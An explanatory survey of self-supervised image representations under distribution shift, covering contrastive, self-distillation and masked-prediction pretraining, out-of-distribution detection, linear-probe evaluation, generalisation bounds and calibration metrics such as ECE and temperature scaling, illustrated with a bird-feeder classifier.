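# Learned representations under distribution shift: in-distribution generalisation and out-of-distribution detection

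## What a learned representation is and how its inputs can shift

A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It learns to do so from a training sample, and its developers normally test it on a second sample of the same kind. In practical use, the inputs rarely stay the same, because cameras age, hospitals buy new scanners, and people upload pictures of things that nobody considered when choosing the classes. Such a change is called distribution shift, where a distribution is the pattern of probabilities that makes some inputs common and others rare. Work on generalisation aims to keep the classifier's answers correct when the data change, while work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag inputs that the classifier should not label.

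In-distribution generalisation and out-of-distribution detection often rely on the same component, a large network already trained on unlabelled data, with a small classifier on top. Whether a network that supports accurate classification also supports reliable detection of out-of-distribution inputs is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how "in-distribution" is defined.

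### The encoder and the linear probe

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, which is the input's representation. ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 23 million weights, produces 2,048 numbers for each photograph. Classification depends on the geometry of these vectors, such as whether photographs of pigeons and crows land in different regions of the space, and no single number need mean anything by itself.

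A linear probe tests that geometry. The engineer freezes the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, computes the representation of every photograph in a labelled set, and fits a single layer on top. For each class, the layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, plus a constant. The softmax function converts these sums, called logits, into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as class probabilities. The layer can only draw flat boundaries through the space, so high accuracy means that the encoder had already separated the classes. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, used a probe's test accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representation. Their best probe reached 76.5% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, which matched a ResNet-50 trained with labels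 throughout.

### Three ways to learn without labels

The encoder in that experiment had learned without labels, through self-supervised pretraining. In this method, an algorithm alters or hides part of each example and trains the network on a task whose answer comes from the original data. The method has three main forms.

Contrastive learning is the form that Chen and colleagues used, in a method they named SimCLR. It takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each view into a representation $h$, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

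$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The numerator measures how well the two views agree. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a small value exaggerates differences in similarity. The denominator adds up the same quantity over every view in the batch except $i$ itself. These views are the true partner and $2(N-1)$ views of other images, called negatives. The fraction therefore behaves like the probability of picking the right partner out of $2N-1$ candidates, and its negative logarithm is a penalty that falls to zero as the probability nears one. At the experiments' default batch size of 4,096, an encoder that gave every pair the same similarity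 would have a probability of 1 in 8,191 and a penalty of about 9.

The choice of alterations determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Blur is one of them, so training favours similar vectors for a sharp and a blurred copy of the same photograph. When Chen and colleagues added blur to strong colour distortion, probe accuracy on clear ImageNet images rose from 63.2% to 64.5%. However, the loss acts on $z$, and engineers discard the projection head after training and keep $h$, which may retain some trace of the blur. Because training uses no labels, the loss also treats photographs of two different pigeons in the same batch as negatives and pushes their vectors apart.

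Self-distillation uses no negatives. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which two networks of identical design, the student and the teacher, each turn a view into a probability distribution over a set of outputs that correspond to no named classes. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's distribution, while the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The student receives both small and large crops but the teacher receives only large ones, so the student may have to produce from a bird's wing what the teacher produces from most of the bird. The two networks could also match by giving the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse. DINO prevents this with two opposed corrections to the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running average so that no one output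 dominates, and sharpening keeps the distribution from going flat. A linear probe on the resulting representations reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet. A smaller DINO encoder reached 78.3% without a trained classifier, using only a vote among the labelled images with the nearest representations, which means that distances between representations already carry a great deal of information about class.

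The last form is the prediction of masked parts. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches, hid 75% of them at random and ran the encoder on the rest. A second network, the decoder, then filled in the missing pixels, and the loss was the squared error on the hidden patches. They discarded the decoder after training. Language models also learn by prediction. BERT hides some of the words in a text, typically 15%, and learns to predict them, while GPT models learn to predict the next word from those before it. Images need heavier masking than text because a missing patch is often easier to guess from its neighbours than a missing word.

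Masked prediction of pixels suits a linear probe less well. One of He and colleagues' large encoders reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning, which updates the encoder's weights along with the new layer. If anything, masked prediction also trains the encoder to keep information about blur rather than discard it, because correctly predicting the missing pixels of a blurred photograph requires that information.

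The boundaries between these families are loose. The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) uses the same three-way division, but *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) groups contrastive learning with self-distillation and separates methods that predict the hidden pixels from those that predict a representation of the hidden part. Some of the strongest encoders combine methods from different families. DINOv3, a 2025 model from Meta, uses both a self-distillation loss on whole images and a masked-prediction loss on patches.

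### Pretraining, reference and deployment data

Suppose a conservation group wants to count the birds at its garden feeders. It downloads an encoder that a company has pretrained on web photographs, labels several thousand clear daylight pictures of forty local species, and fits a linear probe. This setup involves three distributions: the pretraining data, which shaped the encoder; the labelled reference data, which define the task; and the deployment data, which are the images the feeder cameras capture.

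A bat flies past and is photographed. The web photographs used for pretraining almost certainly included bats, but the reference data contain none. If a mammal survey used the same encoder with bats among its labelled classes, the same photograph would be in-distribution (ID). "In-distribution" therefore means little until someone specifies the reference data, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the definition of the distribution depend on the application. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) formalises this for models trained in several stages. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) with respect to a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, so the same input can be ID for pretraining and OOD for fine-tuning.

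Test results are harder to interpret when an encoder's pretraining data overlap with the reference or test data. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) used an automatic balancing procedure to select 1,689 million images from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram images. They added images retrieved for their similarity to chosen datasets, as well as public datasets that included ImageNet. Batches made up only of ImageNet images accounted for 10% of training. A probe on this encoder that uses ImageNet as its reference data therefore relies on images the encoder has already processed many times, and a test set meant to be out-of-distribution may also overlap with the web images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. One remedy is to control the pretraining, which is why Krumpl, Avenhaus and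 Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 networks trained only on ImageNet. Outsiders usually cannot check proprietary language models for overlap, because the pretraining data are not public.

Deployment data normally mix in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Krumpl and colleagues write this mixture as $(1-\pi)P_{\mathrm{ID}} + \pi P_{\mathrm{OOD}}$, where $\pi$ is the share of out-of-distribution inputs. Nobody knows $\pi$ in advance, and it can vary. At a bird feeder, it might be tiny in the morning and large at dusk.

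### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for its correct label. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label alone:

$$P_{\mathrm{dep}}(X) \neq P_{\mathrm{ref}}(X), \qquad P_{\mathrm{dep}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y \mid X)$$

For example, a photograph of a pigeon taken through a wet lens is unlike the reference pictures, but "pigeon" is still the right answer and still on the list of labels. The same is true of a white fancy pigeon if all the labelled pigeons were grey.

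Semantic shift introduces a class $c$ that is not in the label set, so $P_{\mathrm{dep}}(Y=c) > 0$ although $P_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y=c) = 0$. The bat is an example, and every label the classifier can give it is wrong. Many papers write the condition as $P_{\mathrm{dep}}(Y) \neq P_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y)$, which is too broad if taken literally, because a winter with more crows and fewer swallows also changes the label frequencies without introducing a new class. *COOkeD* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring that new classes appear.

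New classes bring new inputs, so semantic shift also changes $P(X)$. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) therefore treats the two kinds of shift as separate axes along which an input can move, and a blurred bat has moved along both. Benchmarks also roughly grade inputs by their distance from the reference data. Near-OOD inputs resemble that data, as a bat in flight resembles a bird, while far-OOD inputs, such as a photograph of a house number, do not. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that the term "near" is misleading because it leaves out covariate shifts that are even closer to the reference data and may cause more of the errors in practice.

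Researchers differ on whether to call the blurred pigeon OOD. It is literally out-of-distribution, since it comes from a different distribution than the reference data. But Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, classify such inputs as "covariate-shifted ID" and keep "OOD" for new classes. Most detection benchmarks follow the same convention.

### One bird classifier, four tasks

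The clear pigeon tests ID generalisation, which means labelling new pictures correctly when they resemble the reference data. The blurred pigeon tests generalisation under covariate shift. The bat tests OOD detection, and it should be flagged because none of the classifier's labels is correct. Failure detection applies to all three pictures, since it aims to flag whatever the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason. The OOD detector in the table looks only for new classes, as is usual.

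| Input | Classifier's label | Right output for an OOD detector | Right output for a failure detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pigeon | pigeon | accept | accept |
| Clear pigeon | crow | accept | flag |
| Blurred pigeon | pigeon | accept | accept |
| Blurred pigeon | crow | accept | flag |
| Bat | any bird | flag | flag |

The two detectors treat the misread pigeons differently. Jaeger and colleagues criticise much of the OOD literature on this point for claiming to catch a classifier's errors while scoring methods on an "outlier label" that ignores whether the classifier was right. Under that protocol, a method earns credit for letting through a clear pigeon that the classifier misread. The criticism applies whenever there is a classifier and its errors are the concern. It is weaker if the group wants to know about bats for their own sake.

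A single representation has to serve all four tasks, so it should ignore the pigeon's blur but register the bat. These requirements are compatible, since the two changes could lie along different directions in the space. The difficulty arises when a detector reduces the representation to one number for "distance from the reference data", because a large value may then come from either the blur or the animal. Yang, Zhou and Liu found this problem with a network trained on handwritten digits. Its detector was supposed to accept digits in other styles, including digits from photographs of house numbers, and to reject letters, clothing and natural scenes. A leading detection method gave scores that failed to separate the groups, and everything passed as in-distribution.

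The encoder may also fail to represent the bat as different from the birds. Training a network only to tell bird species apart doesn't require it to learn the features that distinguish birds from bats. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' representations largely overlapped with the cats', and a distance-based detector did barely better than chance. Self-supervised pretraining isn't restricted to separating a fixed list of classes, which is one reason to hope that it keeps more of the information needed for detection, though its own training task still determines what it discards.

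Researchers also disagree about whether a system should tolerate the blur. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shifts as a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between them. A pigeon in a slightly blurred photo is still recognisable, but if a smear on the lens hides the bird, the system should flag the image. How much deviation to tolerate depends on the application. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that in medical imaging, a cautious system may reject any input that deviates from its training data, whether or not it belongs to a new class.

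### Scores, thresholds and the option not to answer

Confidence is the highest class probability that the classifier assigns to an input. An encoder on its own has no confidence score, a limitation that Vahidi, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) stress in *Diversified Ensemble of Independent Sub-Networks for Robust Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. A score is available only once a probe supplies classes. Calibration is the separate question of whether, for example, predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

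An OOD score is a number that ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they are. The simplest is one minus the confidence, and others use distances between representations. A threshold turns the ranking into a decision: flag every input whose score lies above it. (Many papers reverse the sign, so that high scores mean familiar.)

The most common measure of a detector, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, measures performance at one threshold. By the usual convention the ID inputs are the "positives", so one sets the threshold to accept 95% of them. The FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector then also accepts, so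 lower values are better. For example, with 1,000 clear birds and 200 bats, the detector would accept 950 birds, and if it also accepted 60 bats, the FPR95 would be 30%. Neither measure depends on $\pi$, the share of foreign inputs in real use.

AUROC can also measure failure detection by comparing correct with incorrect predictions instead of ID with OOD inputs. Krumpl and colleagues report both comparisons because a detector may score well by detecting images that are hard to classify rather than images that are OOD.

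In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when such a score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure the result by coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, their network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it had to classify every image. With a confidence threshold set for an error rate of 1%, it answered on 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. Their method guarantees the chosen error rate with high probability, but only for new inputs from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold.

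## Measuring accuracy and calibration on familiar data

The conservation group needs to know how well its classifier does on clear daylight pictures of birds before it considers bats or wet lenses. To find out, it needs labelled pictures that it didn't use to build the classifier. It can then measure how often the classifier's predictions are correct on those pictures and whether the confidences match that rate.

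### Testing a frozen encoder

The group divides its labelled pictures into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and runs each picture through the frozen encoder once to obtain its representation. It fits the linear probe on the training set and uses the validation set to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights. It counts correct answers on the test set only once, at the end. Pictures that one camera took seconds apart should go into the same set, because near-copies of training pictures in the test set would make the test too easy.

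Evaluators can easily overlook the need to put the numbers in a representation on a common scale, by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, found that this makes no difference for some encoders, such as DINO, but raises accuracy considerably for others, especially those trained by masked prediction. An evaluator who skips this step can mistake a badly scaled representation for a poor one.

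Two other common tests are the nearest-neighbour vote and fine-tuning. The nearest-neighbour vote, which Caron and colleagues used on DINO, has no weights to train and depends directly on distances between representations. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so it measures how good a starting point the encoder is rather than what its representations already contain.

Marks and colleagues checked whether these tests rank encoders in the same order. They ran each test on ImageNet with 26 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, then computed Spearman rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The linear probe and the nearest-neighbour vote had a correlation of 0.99 once the representations were on a common scale. Full fine-tuning agreed least with the other tests, with an average correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the linear probe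 and 0.91 for fine-tuning on only 10% of the labels. Marks and colleagues used the same standard settings for every encoder instead of tuning each one, which keeps the comparison fair but may rank an encoder too low if it works best with different settings. Still, for a group that plans to keep its encoder frozen, a ranking by linear probe or nearest neighbours is a better guide than one by fine-tuning.

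Researchers disagree about why masked prediction does so much better after fine-tuning than with a linear probe, as in He and colleagues' experiments. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, attribute the gap to the training task, which makes the encoder keep information about the image without making that information easy for a linear layer to use. Marks and colleagues attribute it to the architecture. Masked-prediction encoders are usually vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, while many older encoders are ResNets. Marks and colleagues compared the two architectures under DINO and a contrastive method, MoCo-v3, and found that the transformers gained relatively more from fine-tuning. This shows that architecture matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the training task, because neither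 DINO nor MoCo-v3 is a masked-prediction method.

### Two meanings of in-distribution generalisation

In learning theory, generalisation usually means the gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new data from the same distribution. Vahidi and colleagues instead use "in-distribution generalisation" to mean both the accuracy of a linear classifier on a frozen encoder and how well the classifier's confidence matches that accuracy.

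A small gap between training and test accuracy does not mean that a probe is accurate. Dubois and colleagues give the example of an encoder that produces the same vector for every image. A probe on top of it can only guess, so it does equally badly on training and test images and the gap is zero. A probe that gets 100% of its training images and 90% of its test images right is far more useful, despite its ten-point gap. Most of the theory concerns the gap, or the error it contributes to, and does not address confidence.

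### Dividing the error between encoder and probe

A poor test result could be due to the encoder or the probe. To help tell which, Dubois and colleagues divide the error into four parts. Approximation error is due to an architecture that couldn't do the task even with ideal weights. Usability error arises when pretraining leaves the classes hard to separate with flat boundaries. Probe generalisation error comes from fitting the probe on a limited number of labelled images, and encoder generalisation error comes from pretraining on a limited number of unlabelled ones.

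Measuring these directly would require an encoder pretrained on unlimited data. Dubois and colleagues instead keep one encoder, pretrained on ImageNet's training set, and change which images they use to train and test the probe.

| Part of the error | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Approximation | training error of a network with the same architecture, trained with labels |
| Usability | the probe's training error, minus the approximation error |
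| Probe generalisation | the probe's error on images used to pretrain the encoder but not to fit the probe, minus the probe's training error |
| Encoder generalisation | the probe's error on entirely new images, minus its error on images used only to pretrain the encoder |

The four estimates add up to the ordinary test error, and the last two add up to the gap between training and test error.

Across 169 encoders, approximation error was negligible and encoder generalisation error was small. Usability error used to be the largest component, but it fell steadily from 2016 to 2019, mostly because of contrastive learning, and probe generalisation error is now the largest. This seems odd, because the encoder is much more complex than the probe and both were trained on the same images in these tests. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the encoder's very large number of weights may help it generalise,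 but they don't settle the question.

Improving one part often worsens another. A longer representation gives the probe more information but also more ways to fit accidents of the training set. With all of ImageNet's labels, an encoder trained with the SwAV method reached 76% accuracy and one trained with the MSN method reached 74%. With three labelled images per class, SwAV's accuracy fell to 37% and MSN's only to 63%. Shortening the representation can help when labels are scarce. Cutting one encoder's representation from 1,536 numbers to 384 lowered accuracy with all labels from 77.3% to 77.0% but raised accuracy with three per class from 49.6% to 57.9%. The bird group has perhaps a hundred pictures per species, which falls between these two settings, so it would do better to compare encoders on its own pictures than to rely on either leaderboard.

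It could not fully divide the errors, though, because the estimates require the probe's training images to be part of the encoder's pretraining data. This is rarely true of an encoder downloaded for a new purpose. Dubois and colleagues name this requirement as the main limitation, and it also rules out the method in many settings where the data shift.

### Bounding the gap

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, ask how large the gap between training and test accuracy can be. They compare normal training with a second run in which each label is replaced by a random one with probability $\eta$. In both runs, they measure accuracy against the true labels.

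Let Train and Test be the two accuracies after normal training. Let Train(η) be the accuracy on the whole training set after the noisy run, and NTrain(η) the accuracy on just those training images that had a wrong label. Then

$$\mathrm{Train}-\mathrm{Test} = \underbrace{[\mathrm{Train}-\mathrm{Train}(\eta)]}_{\text{robustness}} + \underbrace{[\mathrm{NTrain}(\eta)-\mathrm{Test}]}_{\text{rationality}} + \underbrace{[\mathrm{Train}(\eta)-\mathrm{NTrain}(\eta)]}_{\text{memorisation}}$$

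The extra quantities cancel, so this holds for any classifier whatever, and replacing negative brackets by zero turns it into an upper bound. The robustness term is the harm that a few wrong labels do to training accuracy. The rationality term is positive if labelling a pigeon "crow" during training makes the classifier more likely to call that picture a pigeon than if the picture had been left out altogether. A sensible method shouldn't behave like this, since wrong information ought to be no better than none. The memorisation term is large if the classifier simply learns the wrong labels by heart, and this is the term that Bansal and colleagues bound mathematically:

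$$\text{memorisation gap} \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images and $C$ measures the complexity of the probe. The encoder's size doesn't appear in the bound because the encoder was trained without labels and so could not have memorised the wrong ones. The bound on the gap can therefore be small even for a network with tens of millions of weights, provided the probe is simple.

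Setting $C$ to the number of bits needed to describe the probe can make the bound useless. For ten classes and representations of 2,048 numbers, a probe has 20,480 weights. Even at one bit per weight, with 50,000 images and 5% noise, the right-hand side is about 9, while an accuracy gap can't exceed 1. Bansal and colleagues instead use a smaller quantity, an estimate of how much statistical information the probe's deviations from the true labels carry about the label noise. On CIFAR-10, their complete bound on the gap was as low as 4% for one encoder. On ImageNet, they computed it for two encoders and got 47–48%, which rules out the worst cases but doesn't help predict test accuracy.

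The theorem covers only memorisation, so the result is useful only if the other two terms are small. Bansal and colleagues measured both and found them close to zero for most encoders on CIFAR-10 and small on ImageNet. They also prove that a method with a large rationality term could be converted into a more accurate one, though this would require retraining for every new input, which is impractical. The proof gives a reason to expect small rationality terms from good methods but doesn't guarantee them. Their counterexample is an encoder that produces excellent representations for its training images and a vector of zeros for everything else. A linear probe on top would show little memorisation and high training accuracy but fail on every new picture, and the rationality term would account for the whole failure.

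The bound concerns a gap, so an encoder whose representations are equally poor everywhere also satisfies it. The bound applies only while the encoder stays frozen, because fine-tuning exposes the encoder to the labels.

### Why training without labels can separate classes

The bound on the gap does not explain why an encoder that has never been given the word "pigeon" should put pigeons and crows in different regions. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a form of contrastive learning must separate them.

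A graph can represent all the views that cropping, blurring and recolouring could produce from all possible photographs, with each view as a point. The strength of the link between two views is the probability that a single random photograph produces both. Two very different pictures of pigeons may share no views, but a chain of other pigeon pictures, each sharing views with the next, can connect them. Almost no photograph produces both a view that looks like a pigeon and one that looks like a crow. The views of a class therefore form one or several well-connected clusters, with hardly any links to other classes.

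Their loss resembles SimCLR's but is easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

The vectors $f(x)$ and $f(x^+)$ represent two views of one photograph, and the first term lowers the loss when they point the same way. The view $x^-$ comes from an independently chosen photograph, and the second term penalises any similarity between $f(x)$ and $f(x^-)$, positive or negative. HaoChen and colleagues show that minimising this loss amounts to computing the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of links, which the classical method of spectral clustering uses to divide a graph into groups. The encoder's version of these eigenvectors may be rotated or rescaled, but these changes do not affect a linear probe.

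The guarantee depends on two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only one view, so it is small if views rarely blur the line between classes. The second, $\rho_j$, measures how tightly the clusters hold together. To find it, divide the graph into $j$ groups, note the largest share of link strength that leaves any one group, and choose the division that makes this share as small as possible. With $r$ classes and representations of length $k \ge 2r$, the best linear probe has error at most

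$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}^{2}}\right)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms of $k$. The proof runs roughly as follows. If $\alpha$ is small, the correct label almost never changes along a link. A quantity that changes little along links consists almost entirely of the leading eigenvectors, which are exactly what the encoder has learned, so a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation nearly reproduces the label. What the weighted sum misses is at most $\alpha$ divided by an eigenvalue that measures how hard the graph is to cut, and a standard inequality puts that eigenvalue at no less than the order of $\rho^2$.

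Suppose $\rho$ is 0.01. Ignoring the hidden factors, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 1% if $\alpha$ is one in a million, but guarantees nothing if $\alpha$ is one in ten thousand. HaoChen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should normally be far smaller than $\rho^2$. They prove this for artificial data made from well-separated clusters, but for photographs it is a plausible assumption.

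A second theorem deals with finite data by adding one term for the limited number of unlabelled images and another for the limited number of labelled ones. These terms correspond roughly to Dubois and colleagues' encoder and probe generalisation errors, and the original bound corresponds roughly to usability. There is no term for approximation error because HaoChen and colleagues assume that the network can represent a perfect minimiser of the loss. The number of labelled images needed doesn't depend on the encoder's complexity, which agrees with Bansal and colleagues' result.

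The theorem assumes that pretraining, probing and testing all use one distribution of photographs, but the bird group pretrains on photographs from the web and tests on photographs from the garden. The theorem also does not cover self-distillation or masked prediction. It does not constrain confidence either, so a probe that is right 95% of the time could meet the guarantee while reporting a confidence of 0.999 on every picture.

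### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. In a finite test set hardly any two predictions have precisely the same confidence, so the evaluator sorts them into bins of similar confidence and compares averages. A plot of accuracy against confidence, bin by bin, is a reliability diagram, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal.

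The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf the mean confidence. The signed calibration gap is simply the mean confidence over the whole test set minus the accuracy, so it needs no bins.

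Suppose the group tests a small probe that tells pigeons from crows, and gets these 100 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | +0.07 |

With one bin per row, the ECE is $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.07 = 0.06$. Mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.77, so the signed gap is 0.04. The ECE is 0.02 larger because the probe is underconfident in the first row and overconfident in the others, so the first row adds 0.01 to the ECE but subtracts 0.01 from the signed gap. The ECE is always at least the size of the signed gap, and the two are equal in size when every bin errs in the same direction. The signed gap can therefore be small when large errors cancel, but its sign shows whether the probe is overconfident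 or underconfident on average, which the ECE does not show.

### Calibrated but useless

Neither number measures whether the confidences are informative. If forty species visit the feeders equally often, a classifier that gives each species a probability of 1/40 for every picture has a confidence of 0.025 and is right 2.5% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, if the pigeon-and-crow probe kept all its labels but reported a confidence of 0.77 every time, its ECE would fall from 0.06 to zero, but its confidences would no longer distinguish its safe answers from its doubtful ones.

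Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score don't reward this. If $p_i(k)$ is the probability given to class $k$ for input $i$, and $y_i$ is the right class,

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i(y_i), \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k \big(p_i(k) - \mathbb{1}[y_i = k]\big)^2$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Both are proper scoring rules: their expected value is lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities. The ECE is not one, as *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) points out. On the 100 predictions, the original probe has an NLL of 0.523 and a Brier score of 0.335. The version that always reports 0.77 does worse on both, with 0.539 and 0.354, despite its perfect calibration.

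NLL penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A probability of zero for the right class gives an infinite NLL, whereas a single prediction can add at most 2 to the sum in the Brier score. The six wrong answers at confidence 0.95 make up about a third of the probe's total NLL.

Proper scoring rules measure calibration and informativeness together, but the two can be separated. Replacing the confidence in each row of the table with that row's accuracy lowers the Brier score from 0.3350 to 0.3276. The difference of 0.0074 is due to miscalibration, and the rest depends on how well the probe separates easy pictures from hard ones. The same subtraction works for other proper scoring rules, and *V-ECE* (2026) builds an estimator of calibration error on it.

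### How the choice of bins changes the ECE

Merging the first two rows of the table gives a single bin from 0.5 to 0.8, which holds 50 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.66. This bin contributes only 0.005 to the ECE, which falls from 0.06 to 0.04 even though the probe has not changed. The ECE falls because the underconfident and overconfident rows cancel inside one bin. With unlimited data, wide bins can therefore understate the calibration error but not overstate it, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports cases in which the customary 15 bins understated it.

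With limited data, chance inflates the ECE. Accuracy in a small bin will rarely equal the true rate, and because the formula takes absolute values, errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated probe with the confidences in the table would show an average ECE of about 0.05 on 100 predictions, so the measured 0.06 is hardly evidence of miscalibration. Narrower bins inflate the ECE further. With one prediction per bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences around 0.95 would be off by about 0.05 when right and 0.95 when wrong, for an ECE of roughly 0.095.

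According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the upward bias in estimated calibration error is greatest for well-calibrated models and small test sets. Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some bias, because its true error is zero and the estimate is always positive. Comparisons between two well-calibrated classifiers are therefore the least reliable, particularly if their test sets differ in size.

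Evaluators also choose where to place the bin boundaries. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) distinguishes bins of equal width from bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. Modern networks tend to be confident, so most predictions fall into the last few equal-width bins and the others stay nearly empty. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that equal-count bins give a lower bias. Vahidi and colleagues report both the ECE, which uses equal-width bins, and the thresholded adaptive calibration error, which uses equal-count bins and ignores probabilities below 0.01. When there are many classes, this cut-off keeps the many near-zero probabilities from dominating the result.

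How much the choice of bins affects the ECE depends on the data. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) describes a test in which the language model GPT-5.2 stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 while answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The stated confidences clustered on values such as 90, 95 and 100, so small shifts in the bin boundaries moved many predictions to a different bin, and the ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), by contrast, going from 20 to 50 bins barely changed the ECE for most methods and left their ranking the same. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so the bins contain many predictions.

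*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably estimate a version of the expected calibration error (ECE) that uses squared differences. It helps to report an ECE with the bins used, the sample size and a proper scoring rule. A difference of about one percentage point on a small test set is weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.

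### Fitting a temperature

Guo and colleagues drew attention to miscalibration in 2017 by showing that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but overconfident, with an ECE typically between 4% and 10%. They attributed the overconfidence to the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the NLL on them by raising its confidence. In one run on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on test images got worse.

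Their remedy, temperature scaling, leaves the network alone and divides all its logits $z$ by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence by evening out the class probabilities, and one below 1 does the reverse. To fit the temperature $T$, the group stores the probe's logits for a labelled validation set and searches for the value with the lowest NLL, which takes a fraction of a second. The predicted class stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

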